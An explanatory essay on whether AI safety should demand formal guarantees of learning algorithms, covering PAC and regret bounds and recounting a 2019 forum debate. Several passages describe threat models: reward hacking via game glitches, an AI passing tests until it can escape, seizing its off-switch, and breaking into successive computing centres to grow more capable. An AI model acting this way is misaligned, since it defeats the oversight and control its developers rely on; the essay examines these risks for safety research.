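# Should AI safety demand formal guarantees of learning algorithms?

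## What a formal guarantee says about a learning algorithm

A learning algorithm is a procedure that turns data or experience into behaviour. For example, it might turn labelled photographs into a rule for labelling new ones, or millions of games of Go into a program that picks moves. A formal guarantee is a theorem that if certain assumptions hold, the algorithm's error (or loss, or harm) stays below a given limit. Computer scientists have proved such theorems since the 1980s, mostly for algorithms much simpler than the ones behind today's AI products.

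Some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, want such theorems before anyone runs a very powerful system. A natural objection is that learning has worked well without them. There was no useful theorem about how well AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, would play, and nobody has one for the human brain either. People who argue about this often have different theorems in mind, so it helps to begin with a simple one.

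### A bound on error

In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed a definition of successful learning known as "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The simplest PAC bound applies to a learner that sorts inputs into two classes. The learner has a finite list of H candidate rules, or hypotheses, one of which is exactly right. It receives m labelled examples, drawn independently from a single source, and returns any rule that fits all of them. The bound concerns how often that rule will be wrong on new cases from the same source.

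Call a rule bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad rule gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets m independent examples right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most H bad rules. The chance that any of them survives all m examples is therefore at most H·e^(−εm). Require this chance to be no larger than δ, solve for m, and the result is

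m ≥ (1/ε)(ln H + ln(1/δ)).

With that many examples, the learner has a probability of at least 1 − δ of returning a rule that errs on at most a fraction ε of cases. The word "probably" refers to δ, and "approximately" refers to ε.

If H = 2^20, which is about a million rules, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, then ln H is 13.86, ln(1/δ) is 6.91, and the bound is about 2,077 examples, a small number for choosing among a million rules. Increasing confidence by lowering δ to one in a million adds only about 691 examples, but increasing accuracy by lowering ε to one in ten thousand multiplies the bound by a hundred.

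The formula also shows how a guarantee can be true but nearly useless. A neural network with ten million weights, each stored as a 64-bit number, is one of 2^640,000,000 possible networks. At the same ε and δ, the bound requires about 44 billion examples, while networks of roughly that size learn to classify photographs well from about a million. People who say a successful system has no guarantee often mean that the available theorems are this weak.

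Even in the small case, the guarantee from 2,077 examples is weaker than it seems, because the derivation assumed that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, regard this as far too strong an assumption for AI that works in a rich environment. They retell an old parable about a US army network that learned to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. In the pictures, the Soviet tanks all stood in sunshine and the American tanks under cloud, and the network had learned to measure brightness. The parable is consistent with the PAC bound, because brightness is a perfect rule for photographs from that source. The rule fails when a Soviet tank appears on a cloudy day.

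An adversary can cause the same failure on purpose. Taylor and colleagues imagine the Soviets disguising their tanks after hearing of the classifier, and point out that spammers already rewrite their messages in response to spam filters. Deploying the system then changes the source of its inputs, so the theorem no longer applies.

The bound limits error, as measured against the labels or scores that the designers chose, and it holds even if they chose badly. A program that learns to play a video game for points may find a glitch that yields points without any real play, which counts as success by the designers' measure. Taylor and colleagues note that a more capable learner is more likely to find the glitch. AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists misspecified rewards among the points where alignment can break down, along with changed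 inputs, adversarial prompts, failures of human oversight and the emergence of a "hidden optimiser", a process inside the trained model that pursues a goal of its own.

### Regret

A rule that sorts photographs does not change which photograph comes next. An agent that acts in the world does affect what it meets later, and for agents the usual measure is regret: the reward a learner loses, over a period, compared with the best policy for its actual environment. Over T steps,

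R(T) = (reward of the best policy over T steps) − (reward of the learner over T steps).

A regret bound is an upper limit on R(T). Regret is unlikely to be zero, because a learner that starts without knowing which options are good has to try them, and some will be poor.

The strength of a regret bound depends on how fast it grows with the number of steps, T. Suppose R(T) is at most the square root of T. The learner has then lost at most 100 points after 10,000 steps, or 0.01 per step, and at most 1,000 points after a million steps, or 0.001 per step. Total regret can keep growing, but the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Theorists call such regret sublinear. If regret instead grows in proportion to T, say as 0.01 × T, the learner keeps losing an average of 0.01 points per step however long it runs.

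Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, explains in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) why sublinear regret counts as learning. On her account, an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. So an agent learns which of several descriptions of the world is true if it converges on the best behaviour for the true one. The definition requires no access to the agent's internals, which is part of its appeal to anyone who wants one theory to cover very different algorithms.

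Most regret bounds assume there are no traps, meaning that no single action can cause a permanent loss. Many also assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses the learner can consider. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, explains in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* why realizability is hard to satisfy: a complete model of the universe would have to include some 10^80 atoms, including those in the computer that runs the learner. Theorists have results for cases where realizability fails, but Kosoy reports that this theory is much less developed for agents than for classification.

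It also matters when a guarantee takes effect. An asymptotic guarantee is about the limit, where average regret goes to zero. A finite-time guarantee, such as the PAC bound, gives a number for a definite amount of data. In an example from Kosoy, an agent types a string of binary digits into a terminal. The correct password brings a reward, and a wrong one sends the agent back to the start. The game is simple to describe, and no error is permanent. An agent that keeps trying will find the password, so an asymptotic guarantee is easy to get. But if the password has 60 digits and the agent makes a million attempts per second, the search takes about 18,000 years on average. Many plans for safe AI have the system learn what humans value. A proof that it will do so in the limit is of little use by itself, and Kosoy's agenda therefore includes the question of whether the system would have enough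 information within a practical time.

### Average case and worst case

A worst-case guarantee covers the hardest input allowed. An average-case guarantee covers average performance over a stated distribution of inputs, so good results on common inputs can outweigh terrible ones on rare inputs. Many theorems mix the two. Valiant's definition, as UW-Madison's *Introduction to Learning Theory Part 2* sets it out, is worst-case in requiring the learner to succeed for every target rule in the class and every distribution of inputs, but it measures error as an average over inputs. A rule with a 1 per cent error rate may go wrong 10,000 times in a million uses, and the bound does not show which uses those are or how much damage they do.

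Regret has the same feature. A loss of 1,000 points over a million steps could come from many trivial errors or from one disaster that wipes out the reward of a thousand steps. AISI makes this point about training that continues while a system is in use, which gives an average-case regret bound but still allows single errors. The institute's agenda also discusses prover-estimator debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue over an answer so that a weaker judge can assess it. The theorem for this scheme establishes honesty in a fraction 1 − ε of cases. AISI lists what the system might do in the remaining ε as an open problem, which is serious if an attacker can steer the system towards those cases.

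How much this matters depends on the stakes. Byrnes uses alignment researcher Paul Christiano's definition of a low-stakes situation as one where "we care very little about any small number of decisions". An average-case guarantee is about all one could want for a film recommender. Taylor and colleagues consider high-stakes situations, and ask for guarantees of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes."

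Theorems of roughly that form exist. Taylor and colleagues cite the KWIK ("knows what it knows") framework, in which a learner may answer "don't know" a limited number of times but must otherwise answer accurately. Given a finite list of H rules, the learner keeps every rule that fits the data so far. If the remaining rules agree on a new input, it gives their answer. If they disagree, it outputs "don't know", asks for the correct label and discards the rules that got it wrong. Each question removes at least one rule, so the learner asks at most H − 1 questions. As long as the labels are correct and the true rule is on the list, it never gives a wrong answer, even if an adversary picks every input. With the million rules of the earlier example, it may have to ask 1,048,575 questions, compared with 2,077 examples for the average-case bound. Removing the last 1 per cent of errors can therefore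 take up to about 500 times as many labels, and someone must be available to provide them.

### Algorithm, model and system

All the theorems so far guarantee that a learning algorithm will probably return something good, whatever data arrive from the source. A guarantee can also concern one trained model, the particular network or rule that came out of one training run, and either kind of guarantee can hold without the other. Suppose a finished model is tested on fresh examples from the source it will face and gets every one right. The earlier derivation now applies with H = 1, because there is only one rule to consider, and about 691 correct trials are enough for the same ε and δ. This number doesn't depend on the size of the network, so a network with ten million weights needs no more trials than one with ten.

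So a test, together with a little statistics, can yield a formal guarantee, and the dispute is not between people who prove and people who test. But the trials have to come from the conditions the model will meet, which is hard to arrange if those conditions lie in the future or if the model behaves differently when it is under test. Testing also can't practically establish very small error rates, because showing a failure rate below one in a billion at the same confidence takes nearly seven billion trials without a failure.

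Formal verification is another way to get a theorem about a particular program or network. A computer checks a proof that it meets a precise specification. This works well for a sorting routine because we can state exactly what it should do, which is to return the same items in order. Nobody can write a comparable specification for "this photograph shows a tank", which is why engineers use learning for that task. Verifiers can still prove narrower facts about a network, such as that no change below a certain size to one photograph's pixels will alter its label. This is a worst-case result, but it doesn't show that the label is correct. Similarly, verifying a learning algorithm's code rules out bugs in the implementation, but whether the bug-free algorithm learns the right thing is a question for learning theory.

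The whole system in use matters more for safety than the algorithm or the model alone. That system includes the hardware, the users and whatever it can reach through a network. A theorem about it needs a mathematical description of its surroundings, and the guarantee does not cover anything the description leaves out. Byrnes notes that the theorems in Kosoy's programme would cover only what the AI sends through its intended output channel. If the AI used an operating system bug to get onto the internet, the theorems would not apply, and some other safeguard would have to stop it. Kosoy does not expect proofs to remove all doubt. She compares them with proofs in cryptography, which do not protect someone who uses a birthday as a password. She argues that proofs help by providing a stated list of assumptions to check, in place of a chain of heuristic steps, any of which might be wrong.

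Regret bounds are about how well an algorithm scores, so they bear on safety only through the choice of objective. In Byrnes's deliberately silly example, if the objective is "don't kill anyone" and a theorem shows that the AI scores well on it, then the AI won't kill too many people. The conclusion is only "not too many" because of the average-case problem again. In the more serious version, seizing control of its own off-switch would give the AI a bad score, which would violate the regret bound, so the AI will not do it.

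Byrnes finds this suspiciously easy. He suspects that any algorithm able to invent new concepts at a human level will have something like goals of its own, which may differ from the objective. If so, nobody can prove the regret bound without first proving that the goals match the objective, and the proof would have to solve most of the safety problem. That inference seems right, but whether capable learners must have such goals is an empirical question that the theorems do not settle.

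### Three ways to lack a guarantee

"AlphaGo has no guarantee" can mean that nobody knows a useful theorem about it, that no such theorem exists, or that AlphaGo didn't need one. People who make the argument from brains and AlphaGo tend to switch between these claims, although each needs its own support. The first is a fact about the current state of mathematics. The second would take an impossibility proof, or at least a reason to think the system is too irregular for any compact theory. The third depends on what happens if the system fails.

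Kosoy and Byrnes disagree about whether capable learning algorithms must have provable regret bounds. In a reply to Byrnes's essay, Kosoy claims that any reinforcement learning algorithm worthy of the name must have vanishing average regret relative to some natural set of assumptions about the world, and that the deep learning versions already satisfy such bounds, though theorists cannot yet state the assumptions or the rate. On that view, an algorithm's success suggests that a bound can be proved even if no one has proved it yet. Byrnes thinks it possible that the algorithms capable of human-level concept invention have no provable regret bounds. Neither position implies that a powerful AI would be safe to run without a proven regret bound.

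In 2018 and 2019, safety researchers argued over two claims about powerful AI that should be kept separate. The normative claim is that building powerful AI without proof-level guarantees would be irresponsible. The empirical claim is that running powerful AI without such guarantees makes catastrophe nearly inevitable. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent rejects the empirical claim but may still accept the normative one, because 5 per cent is a large risk to take with everybody's future. AlphaGo is some evidence against the claim that learning systems without formal guarantees are bound to fail. But since the worst it could do was lose a game of Go, it has much less bearing on what would be responsible.

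## The forum debate of 2018 and 2019 over proof-level guarantees

In August 2019 a researcher presented the normative and empirical claims together in *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019), a discussion page on LessWrong, a web forum that hosted much of the early debate about AI safety. The researcher had the impression that many people wanted something close to a proof before anyone built powerful AI. Some had agreed with the empirical claim in conversation, but further discussion showed that they held only the normative one. The researcher therefore asked whether anyone really believed the empirical claim, why, and how hard the proofs would be to get.

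The questioner rejected the empirical claim and was unsure about the normative one, since building powerful AI sooner might bring great benefits, including less risk from other threats to human survival. The post also sketched the best short case for the empirical claim. Powerful AI will change the world, so its effects will be either very good or very bad. Human values are fragile, meaning that a goal that captures most of them can still lead to disaster, so bad outcomes are far more likely than good ones. Only a proof could rule out every bad outcome. The questioner would probably have accepted this argument if the only way to build AI were to give a perfect maximiser a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes), but developers have other options.

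### Earlier statements

One participant searched LessWrong and a related site, Arbital, for anyone who had made the empirical claim, and found one near match. It was a 2012 reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had suggested building AI as a tool that advises people rather than acting on its own. Yudkowsky wrote that if an AI's self-modification were proven stable, the AI might work, though the proof would not guarantee safety, but "if you try to get by with no proofs at all, doom is guaranteed."

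The proof Yudkowsky had in mind concerned whether an AI that rewrites its own code stays stable as it does so, although the last clause of the quotation sounds like the empirical claim. Stability is much narrower than "running this AI will be beneficial" and much easier to state in mathematics. The participant who found the quotation knew of no serious proposal to formalise the broader statement. Christiano questioned even the narrow proof, arguing that a human-level reasoner would treat self-improvement as a special case of making decisions under logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows, such as a distant digit of pi. On this view, researchers would probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, or could safely leave it to the AI.

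Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build human-level AI, had objected to this line of thought in a 2010 essay. He said Yudkowsky's institute held what he called the "Scary Idea", that anyone who builds advanced AI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. Goertzel did not think the institute had made a rigorous case for this. He proposed building weak early systems, studying how they behave, and developing a theory of their ethics from the results.

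In its own research agenda, MIRI asked for something less than a proof of benefit. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, begin with an experiment by Bird and Layzell, who used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program used the tracks on a circuit board as a makeshift radio and picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. It could not have found this solution in a simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein expect much stranger solutions from a system more intelligent than its designers. They therefore consider extensive testing insufficient if developers have only a gut feeling that a system that worked in tests will keep working in real use.

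They also want a formal understanding, in which researchers know precisely what problem the system is meant to solve and why this particular system should solve it. The second part has to wait until somebody has designed such a system, but work on the first can start at once.

Soares and Fallenstein use computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because a machine proceeds by necessary steps and no chess move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal chess player that searches the tree of all possible continuations and works backwards from the end. Nobody can build the full tree, but programmers can use the idea to say what a practical shortcut approximates. Soares and Fallenstein want an equivalent for general intelligence. They accept that application came before theory in many fields, but argue that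 some theory has to come first where mistakes can kill people. Shannon's description included no proof that any practical program would play well, so the chess standard is much weaker than the phrase "proof-level guarantee" suggests, and someone could accept it in full and still reject the empirical claim.

### Proof as evidence of understanding

One participant in the 2019 thread did believe the empirical claim. The participant thought that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as versatile as a person, would probably be optimising something, and that open-ended optimisation tends to go badly when its target is slightly wrong. The participant compared the AI to a genie that grants wishes without caring about the wisher. If a few people checked the wording of a wish by intuition and ran some tests, the genie would still find a loophole, because it is cleverer than they are.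 Asking the genie to study people for a year and then make them happy would not solve the problem, because the AI would learn from some stand-in for happiness, and that stand-in would also have to be safe to optimise.

A critic answered that tests could do more than feed in inputs and watch outputs. Researchers could ask which actions would best serve the AI's target if the AI had great power, or look inside the AI to see whether it checks for chances to deceive people. The critic admitted that this needs much better interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. But anyone who says that only proofs will work has to show that such tools will never exist or would not help.

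The believer agreed that such tools would help and expected that proofs would then be easy, meaning a year or two of work for a team of experts. A proof that a sorting program works breaks "sorted" down into a small set of comparisons between pairs of items, which avoids trying every possible list. The programmer needs the same idea to write the program. The believer thought researchers lacked an equivalent idea of what it means for an AI to be aligned, that is, to pursue what people want. Once they had it, the believer argued, they could build an AI that passes the deception check by construction.

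The critic doubted that "deception", "aligned" or "want" has an exact definition, as "sorted" does. People can recognise clear cases even if they disagree about borderline ones, and recognising clear cases is enough for testing but not for a theorem. Someone who reads a conversation between Alice and Bob may be able to tell whether Bob is manipulating her, but proving that Bob will never manipulate anyone looks impossible.

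When pressed on why a lack of proofs should mean doom, the believer changed the claim, saying that proofs themselves play a fairly minor role in keeping anyone safe. On this view, their absence matters because people who cannot prove anything about a system very likely do not understand it well enough to predict whether it is safe. The two then disagreed about whether engineers in other fields get their confidence mainly from understanding or from tests.

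This position is more plausible than the one the questioner set out to find, but it weakens the link between missing proofs and catastrophe. A missing proof is evidence that people don't understand a system, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often people who do understand such a system can prove things about it. For sorting programs, they nearly always can. If the critic is right about words like "deception", a team might understand its AI very well and still have no theorem, so the missing theorem would be weak evidence of danger. The believer's inference holds only if alignment resembles sorting in this respect, and nobody in the thread had an argument that settled whether it does.

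Others in the thread also valued proofs mainly for the understanding behind them. One quoted an alignment researcher who wanted to replace statements like "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone" with an explanation of which settings a neural network can reach through training, and why none of them would lead it to work out how to kill the programmers. The researcher admitted that this explanation leans too heavily on talk of goals, and it is not a theorem, but a mathematician could at least start to investigate whether it is true.

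Another participant saw difficulty in formalising an argument as a warning sign, and gave the example of an AI that maximises smiles. The idea is intuitively appealing because people smile when they are happy. Suppose someone trains a network to recognise smiling faces and connects it to AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power. In the laboratory, the best it can do is make the scientists smile at its camera, so it appears to work. Once it escapes, it fills the universe with cameras pointed at smiley faces. Anyone who tried to turn "people smile when they are happy" into a precise premise would have a good chance of noticing the flaw.

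Formalising can also hide an error. The participant who had found Yudkowsky's remark pointed out that turning "running this AI will be beneficial" into mathematics is an informal process, and argued that people can trust the result only if many competent reviewers look for flaws in it and find none. Those reviewers could instead look for flaws directly in the AI's design, and prove or test narrower statements about it. The formal route leaves them less to inspect, because they check only the definition rather than the whole design. But finding the proof may take a lot of resources, and designing an AI to allow a proof may make it less competitive. The participant thought it too early to choose between the routes, and concluded that the empirical claim did not quite make sense as written, because a proof of benefit would also rest on informal judgement.

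### The weaker empirical claim

Another participant believed only that catastrophe was "not unlikely". They could imagine worlds in which an AI without proofs leads to disaster and worlds in which it does not, and did not know which was the real one. Averaging over these worlds gave them a sizeable probability of catastrophe. Someone else similarly took seriously some models of the future in which the empirical claim is true, but thought nobody who allowed for their own uncertainty could say "nearly inevitable".

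The case for the weaker claim starts from the minimal requirement that the first powerful AI must block competing dangerous AI projects without doing harm itself. This excludes harmless but useless designs, such as an AI that values all outcomes equally. Any AI that meets the requirement has to make long-term plans at some level, even if its designers avoid giving it an explicit goal. For instance, an AI built to do only what its overseers would approve of still has to learn to make good plans that they will approve. A superhuman ability to plan anywhere inside the system might be turned to the wrong ends. An AI can also be dangerous without making long plans, since one that pushes hard enough for approval might produce an idea that spreads through human minds like a virus.

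The critic replied that current AI systems do not look like long-term planners and that AGI will probably resemble them. The critic offered this as a belief about the future and had no further argument for anyone who expected AGI to be very different. The participant who had made the argument agreed that it did not justify confidence in the strong claim.

This participant also gave the most definite answer on how achievable proofs are, arguing that researchers should aim for a mathematical theory of AI and a mathematical model of their particular AI in which they can prove it safe. They would have to check the model's assumptions using neuroscience, evolutionary biology, physics and experiments with algorithms. The proof could rest on unproved conjectures if these were precise and mathematicians had great confidence in them. Ideally, formal verification would then show that the theorem holds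 for the actual code. This plan is close to Kosoy's programme. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* describes that programme as looking first for properties that would make an AGI safe and then for algorithms that provably have them. The critic thought the plan very optimistic, but called this an intuition and did not want to discourage anyone from trying.

### Confidence without proof

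The questioner responded to the empirical claim by arguing that people become confident of things in many ways besides proof. For example, people trust their plans for catching a flight without having proved that the plans will work or learned to catch flights by trial and error. A participant agreed that this point is underappreciated, but argued that because philosophers cannot yet explain why such informal reasoning works so well, people do not know when it will stop working. It might serve researchers well in the early stages of AGI and then fail as they deal with systems far more intelligent than they are.

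Two researchers argued over the same point in a separate discussion about intent alignment, Christiano's term for the problem of making an AI try to do what its operator wants. The first held that experiments are useful only with a theory for drawing conclusions from them: "Without theory you cannot extrapolate." The second asked how, in that case, people manage to make a sandwich from ingredients in an arrangement they have never seen before, and argued that for a complex real environment the choice is often between proving nothing and proving something from false assumptions. The first replied that a mathematician can work out how far reality may depart from the assumptions before the conclusion fails, and others can then check that the departure is small enough.

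The defender also described a standard between a proof and a hunch. A programmer who writes code to check whether an item is in a list doesn't prove a theorem, but could justify each step if asked. Mathematicians work in much the same way, since few published proofs are detailed enough for a computer to check. On this view, informal reasoning is good enough if someone could make its steps formal with enough effort. The reasoning people use to catch a flight would not meet this standard, and neither would most arguments about the risks of AI, including the argument that AI without proofs leads to doom.

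In the 2019 thread, a participant contrasted mathematical analysis with experiment and said that only analysis could show how very capable systems will behave. Critics objected that evolutionary biologists often reason without either, and that the paper that introduced the idea of a hidden optimiser had used neither. The participant accepted that the contrast was too simple. They argued instead that a fairly rough argument that an AI is dangerous is enough reason not to switch it on, but an argument for switching it on has to be much stronger, because extinction is so much worse than a delay in the benefits of technology. The participant wanted a small set of assumptions, each very likely to be true, that together would guarantee against catastrophe.

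The set of assumptions has to be small because each uncertain assumption lowers the chance that all of them hold. If ten independent assumptions are each 99 per cent likely, the chance that all ten hold is only about 90 per cent.

In *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, Worley (2018) applies a similar asymmetry to the choice of research. Worley expects attempts at alignment to end mostly in complete success or existential catastrophe, and so argues that researchers should risk rejecting an approach that would have worked rather than risk pursuing one that unexpectedly fails. But a researcher who rejects every doubtful approach may have nothing to offer when someone else builds the AI anyway, a risk that Worley's two outcomes leave out.

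A critic in the thread found the normative position reasonable and agreed that informal arguments could not give them more than 99 per cent confidence. But they thought it overwhelmingly likely that somebody would deploy AGI with less confidence than anyone should want, whatever safety researchers did. The normative claim would interest them a great deal if they controlled the decision, but they didn't, so they wanted to know which work would reduce the risk most. The two sides could therefore disagree about what a researcher should work on next even if they agreed about what a responsible world would do.

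### Adversaries and the coin example

The questioner thought the best argument for proof came from computer security. Good results on ordinary cases are poor evidence that a system is secure, because an adversary will look for the cases nobody checked. The questioner considered it "somewhat true" that only proof gives confidence against an adversary. But an AI is an adversary only if it works against its makers, and the questioner believed that people could become confident without proofs that a given AI would not do so.

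A second forum discussion made the same distinction. A researcher had described a learning method in terms of guarantees, then surprised a reader by saying that it probably did not need a provable bound, because its developers would be able to tell whether it was working and it would not face an adversary. The reader was not fully reassured. An algorithm might work well in practice even though its only provable bound is exponential, then meet an unusually hard task, or a change of circumstances might make many tasks harder at once. The reader wondered whether the plan was to notice this while the system was running, and then train it more or switch methods. That plan would be adequate for a failure that shows up as slow or poor learning, but not for one that an intelligent system is trying to hide.

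An example from the discussion of intent alignment makes the difference easy to calculate. Someone will flip a fair coin 21 times, and you must say whether heads or tails came up more often. You cannot see the flips, but you can build one of two machines to report them. Machine A is easy to build but has a 1 per cent chance of misreporting each flip. Machine B never makes a mistake, but you have only a 50 per cent chance of finishing it in time. The researcher who invented the example concluded that A is much the better plan, and used it to show that an easier, riskier option can be the right choice. The researcher also warned against reading the example as a full model of AI alignment.

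Nobody in the discussion worked out the odds, so the figures here are calculated from the set-up. Machine B gives the right answer if it is ready, and otherwise you guess, so you are right 75 per cent of the time. Machine A goes wrong mainly when the flips divide 11 to 10, which happens 33.6 per cent of the time. A single error can then reverse the majority, and the chance that errors do so is about 9.5 per cent. When the flips divide 12 to 9, reversing the majority takes at least two errors in the same direction, and the chance falls to about 0.6 per cent. Wider margins add very little to the chance of a wrong answer. Overall, Machine A is right about 96.6 per cent of the time.

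Suppose an adversary knows the true flips, sees all of A's reports and may change one of them. The adversary can then make A wrong whenever A would have been right by a single flip.

| What happens to machine A's reports | A names the right majority |
|---|---|
| 1% random error on each flip | 96.6% |
| One false report on a randomly chosen flip, no other errors | 82.4% |
| One false report chosen by the adversary, no other errors | 66.4% |
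| One false report chosen by the adversary, plus the 1% errors | 66.2% |
| Two false reports chosen by the adversary, plus the 1% errors | 38.3% |

The second and third rows each contain one false report, but A loses another 16 percentage points in the third only because somebody chose where to put it. Two well-chosen changes make A worse than guessing. The usual 1 per cent errors make almost no further difference.

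If the only errors are random, B is the better plan only if you have more than about a 93 per cent chance of finishing it, but a 33 per cent chance is enough if the adversary can make one change and B's reports cannot be altered. So a rough method suffices when its errors are rare, independent of one another and not concentrated in the close calls. An observed error rate of 1 per cent does not show that the last condition holds.

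The example also assumes a deadline by which you must answer, whether or not B is ready. Someone who holds the normative claim would ask why you can't wait until B is ready. If you can wait and a wrong answer would be fatal, A's 3.4 per cent is too high and A loses its advantage. If other people will force an answer anyway, as the critic of the normative claim expected, the deadline is realistic and A looks good again.

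The harder problem is finding out whether there is an adversary. One participant observed that an AI with harmful goals would try to pass its tests until it was powerful enough to escape. Such an AI would therefore have a reason to fool tests of whether it works against its makers. The questioner proposed a "broad basin of corrigibility" as an alternative, meaning that an AI roughly willing to accept correction would not need to have human values exactly right. Another participant replied that, as far as they knew, only intuition supported this. Interpretability might give better evidence, since it could reveal a plan that the AI's behaviour conceals, but in 2019 its supporters were counting on tools that did not yet exist.

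### Will smaller failures come first?

Some participants saw learning from survivable mistakes as the main alternative to proof. One of them predicted that any failure severe enough to threaten humanity would be preceded by lesser failures, possibly still very bad, with the same underlying cause, and that researchers would notice these failures, understand them and fix the cause. This participant expected people to disagree mainly about whether developers would fix the cause or only cover the symptom.

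Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, put a number on this prediction the same month. In *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, he guessed at a 90 per cent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, assuming no extra effort from people now motivated by concern for the long-term future. He called the figure extremely rough. According to Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, he was confident largely because he expected AI to develop fairly gradually and researchers to correct safety problems as they appeared. Someone who shares his estimate can still accept the normative claim.

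Christiano was also more optimistic than researchers at MIRI. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* gives two of his reasons: few problems are bad enough to reduce the future's expected value by a tenth, and there are several "saving throws", further chances to avoid disaster if one defence fails. He also thought that clean algorithmic problems usually get solved within about ten years or turn out to be provably impossible. A commentator who agreed with much of this doubted that AI risk is a clean algorithmic problem, because nobody can state it without intuitive terms like "trying to do something", which is also an obstacle to a proof.

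The main objection to the prediction was that capable systems may fail in new ways. An AI might pursue a fairly good proxy for what people want and behave well while it is weak, then become capable enough to satisfy the proxy in ways nobody intended. Its earlier behaviour would not have included a small version of this failure. A defender of the prediction replied that people already know this pattern from recommender systems, which maximise clicks and find unwelcome ways to get them, and that developers who have seen it happen should demand a good reason to think their new system will not repeat it. The defender similarly argued that a hostile AI produced by training must at some point learn that working against people benefits it, and that somebody could notice that stage.

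Both replies depend on people noticing the early signs and interpreting them correctly. Another participant doubted that they would, because an AI might be superhuman at some skills but fail at things people find easy, leading observers to underestimate it. They gave the deliberately unrealistic example of an AI that cannot hold a conversation but can carry out a sophisticated secret plan to take over the world. More seriously, they worried about a system that makes copies or assistants which its owners lose track of. The defender answered that such schemes need good long-term planning, which is likely to be among the last abilities AI acquires, but the participant thought a few narrow skills might be enough.

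*AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* also gives a different argument for how a failure could occur without smaller ones before it. An AI could break into a computing centre, use the extra machines to make itself more capable, and then break into a better-defended centre. An AI below some level of skill would be caught, so almost none would try this and the few that did would be stopped early. Once an AI passed that level, each success would make the next one easier. Developers would therefore have few early attempts to learn from.

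Others in the thread objected that less advanced AI systems would already have exploited the easiest targets, and that the owners of the first centre might detect the intrusion before the AI reached a second. Some AI systems might also be much less cautious than people and gamble on poor odds. This would produce more of the early, clumsy attempts that participants called "sinister stumbles", and so more warnings, but a reckless AI might also take a gamble that endangers everyone.

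AI developers can check the prediction that smaller failures come first against the years of failures they have seen since. But survivable failures, however many there are, cannot show that every dangerous kind of failure has a survivable version. The participant who asked for stronger theory made this point in 2019, saying they could see how an experimental approach might lead to safe AI if someone could show that all the problems of very capable systems appear first in weaker ones.

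## The human brain

The most familiar argument against demanding proofs is based on the human brain, a powerful learner that nobody has proved safe or reliable. Evolution produced it through variation and natural selection, without a theorem or even a specification, and it can learn chess, Portuguese and organic chemistry. Nobody has found a useful bound on how badly a brain can fail, yet people are allowed to fly aircraft and run nuclear reactors, and hardly anyone thinks this irresponsible. On this argument, neither intelligence nor reasonable trust in it needs a theorem, and demanding one holds AI to a standard that people would fail.

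This argument needs four premises: that evolution reached general intelligence without proofs, that the brain satisfies no guarantee, that people are right to trust one another with dangerous machines, and that their reasons would also apply to an AI. Evolution used no proofs, but it worked by discarding failures, and biologists estimate that more than 99 per cent of the species that ever lived are extinct. Such a process can continue only if each failure leaves plenty of other organisms alive. People who want guarantees for powerful AI doubt that its failures would be so contained.

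### A guarantee nobody has found

Nobody knows of a formal guarantee that the brain satisfies, but this doesn't show that none exists. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy observes that evolution selected humans for tasks like gathering berries and running away from lions, yet they turned out reasonably good at writing code and designing rockets. She takes this as a hint of an underlying frequentist guarantee, meaning a theorem that a learner will eventually do well in every environment of some class. A guarantee of good average performance across many imaginable universes would not explain why people do well in this one.

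Such a theorem could not cover every environment, because no learner can do better than guessing in a world where the past has no bearing on the future. It would have to cover a class of environments defined by something that berry patches and rocket engines share and a random world lacks, such as stable laws, lasting objects, or problems that divide into parts. Nobody has used such properties to define a class with a proved bound. Kosoy notes that theorists have efficient algorithms for some classes, such as environments with few states. But these are too simple to describe the real world, and the results assume there are no traps, or irreversible mistakes, whereas a forager can die from eating the wrong mushroom.

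Selection and culture might explain the same fact without a theorem. Code and rockets are on Kosoy's list because people succeeded at them, and people designed programming languages for other people to use. Hardly anyone can identify the animal in a photograph from a printed column of its pixel values, although the numbers contain everything in the picture. Humans had also existed for roughly 300,000 years, and had written about physics for centuries, before the first liquid-fuelled rocket flew in 1926. A bound that fitted this history might describe a large population that keeps records but reveal little about what one brain can learn in one lifetime.

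Culture can't be the whole explanation, though, because each brain has to be able to absorb it. A child whose ancestors never saw writing can learn to program, but a chimpanzee raised among programmers can't. Individual learners therefore have some general ability, and Kosoy's inference is a fair reason to look for a theory of it. The inference is much weaker evidence that such a theory would give a useful rate of learning. To justify that confidence, a theory would have to predict where people fail and how many examples they need, as well as where they succeed.

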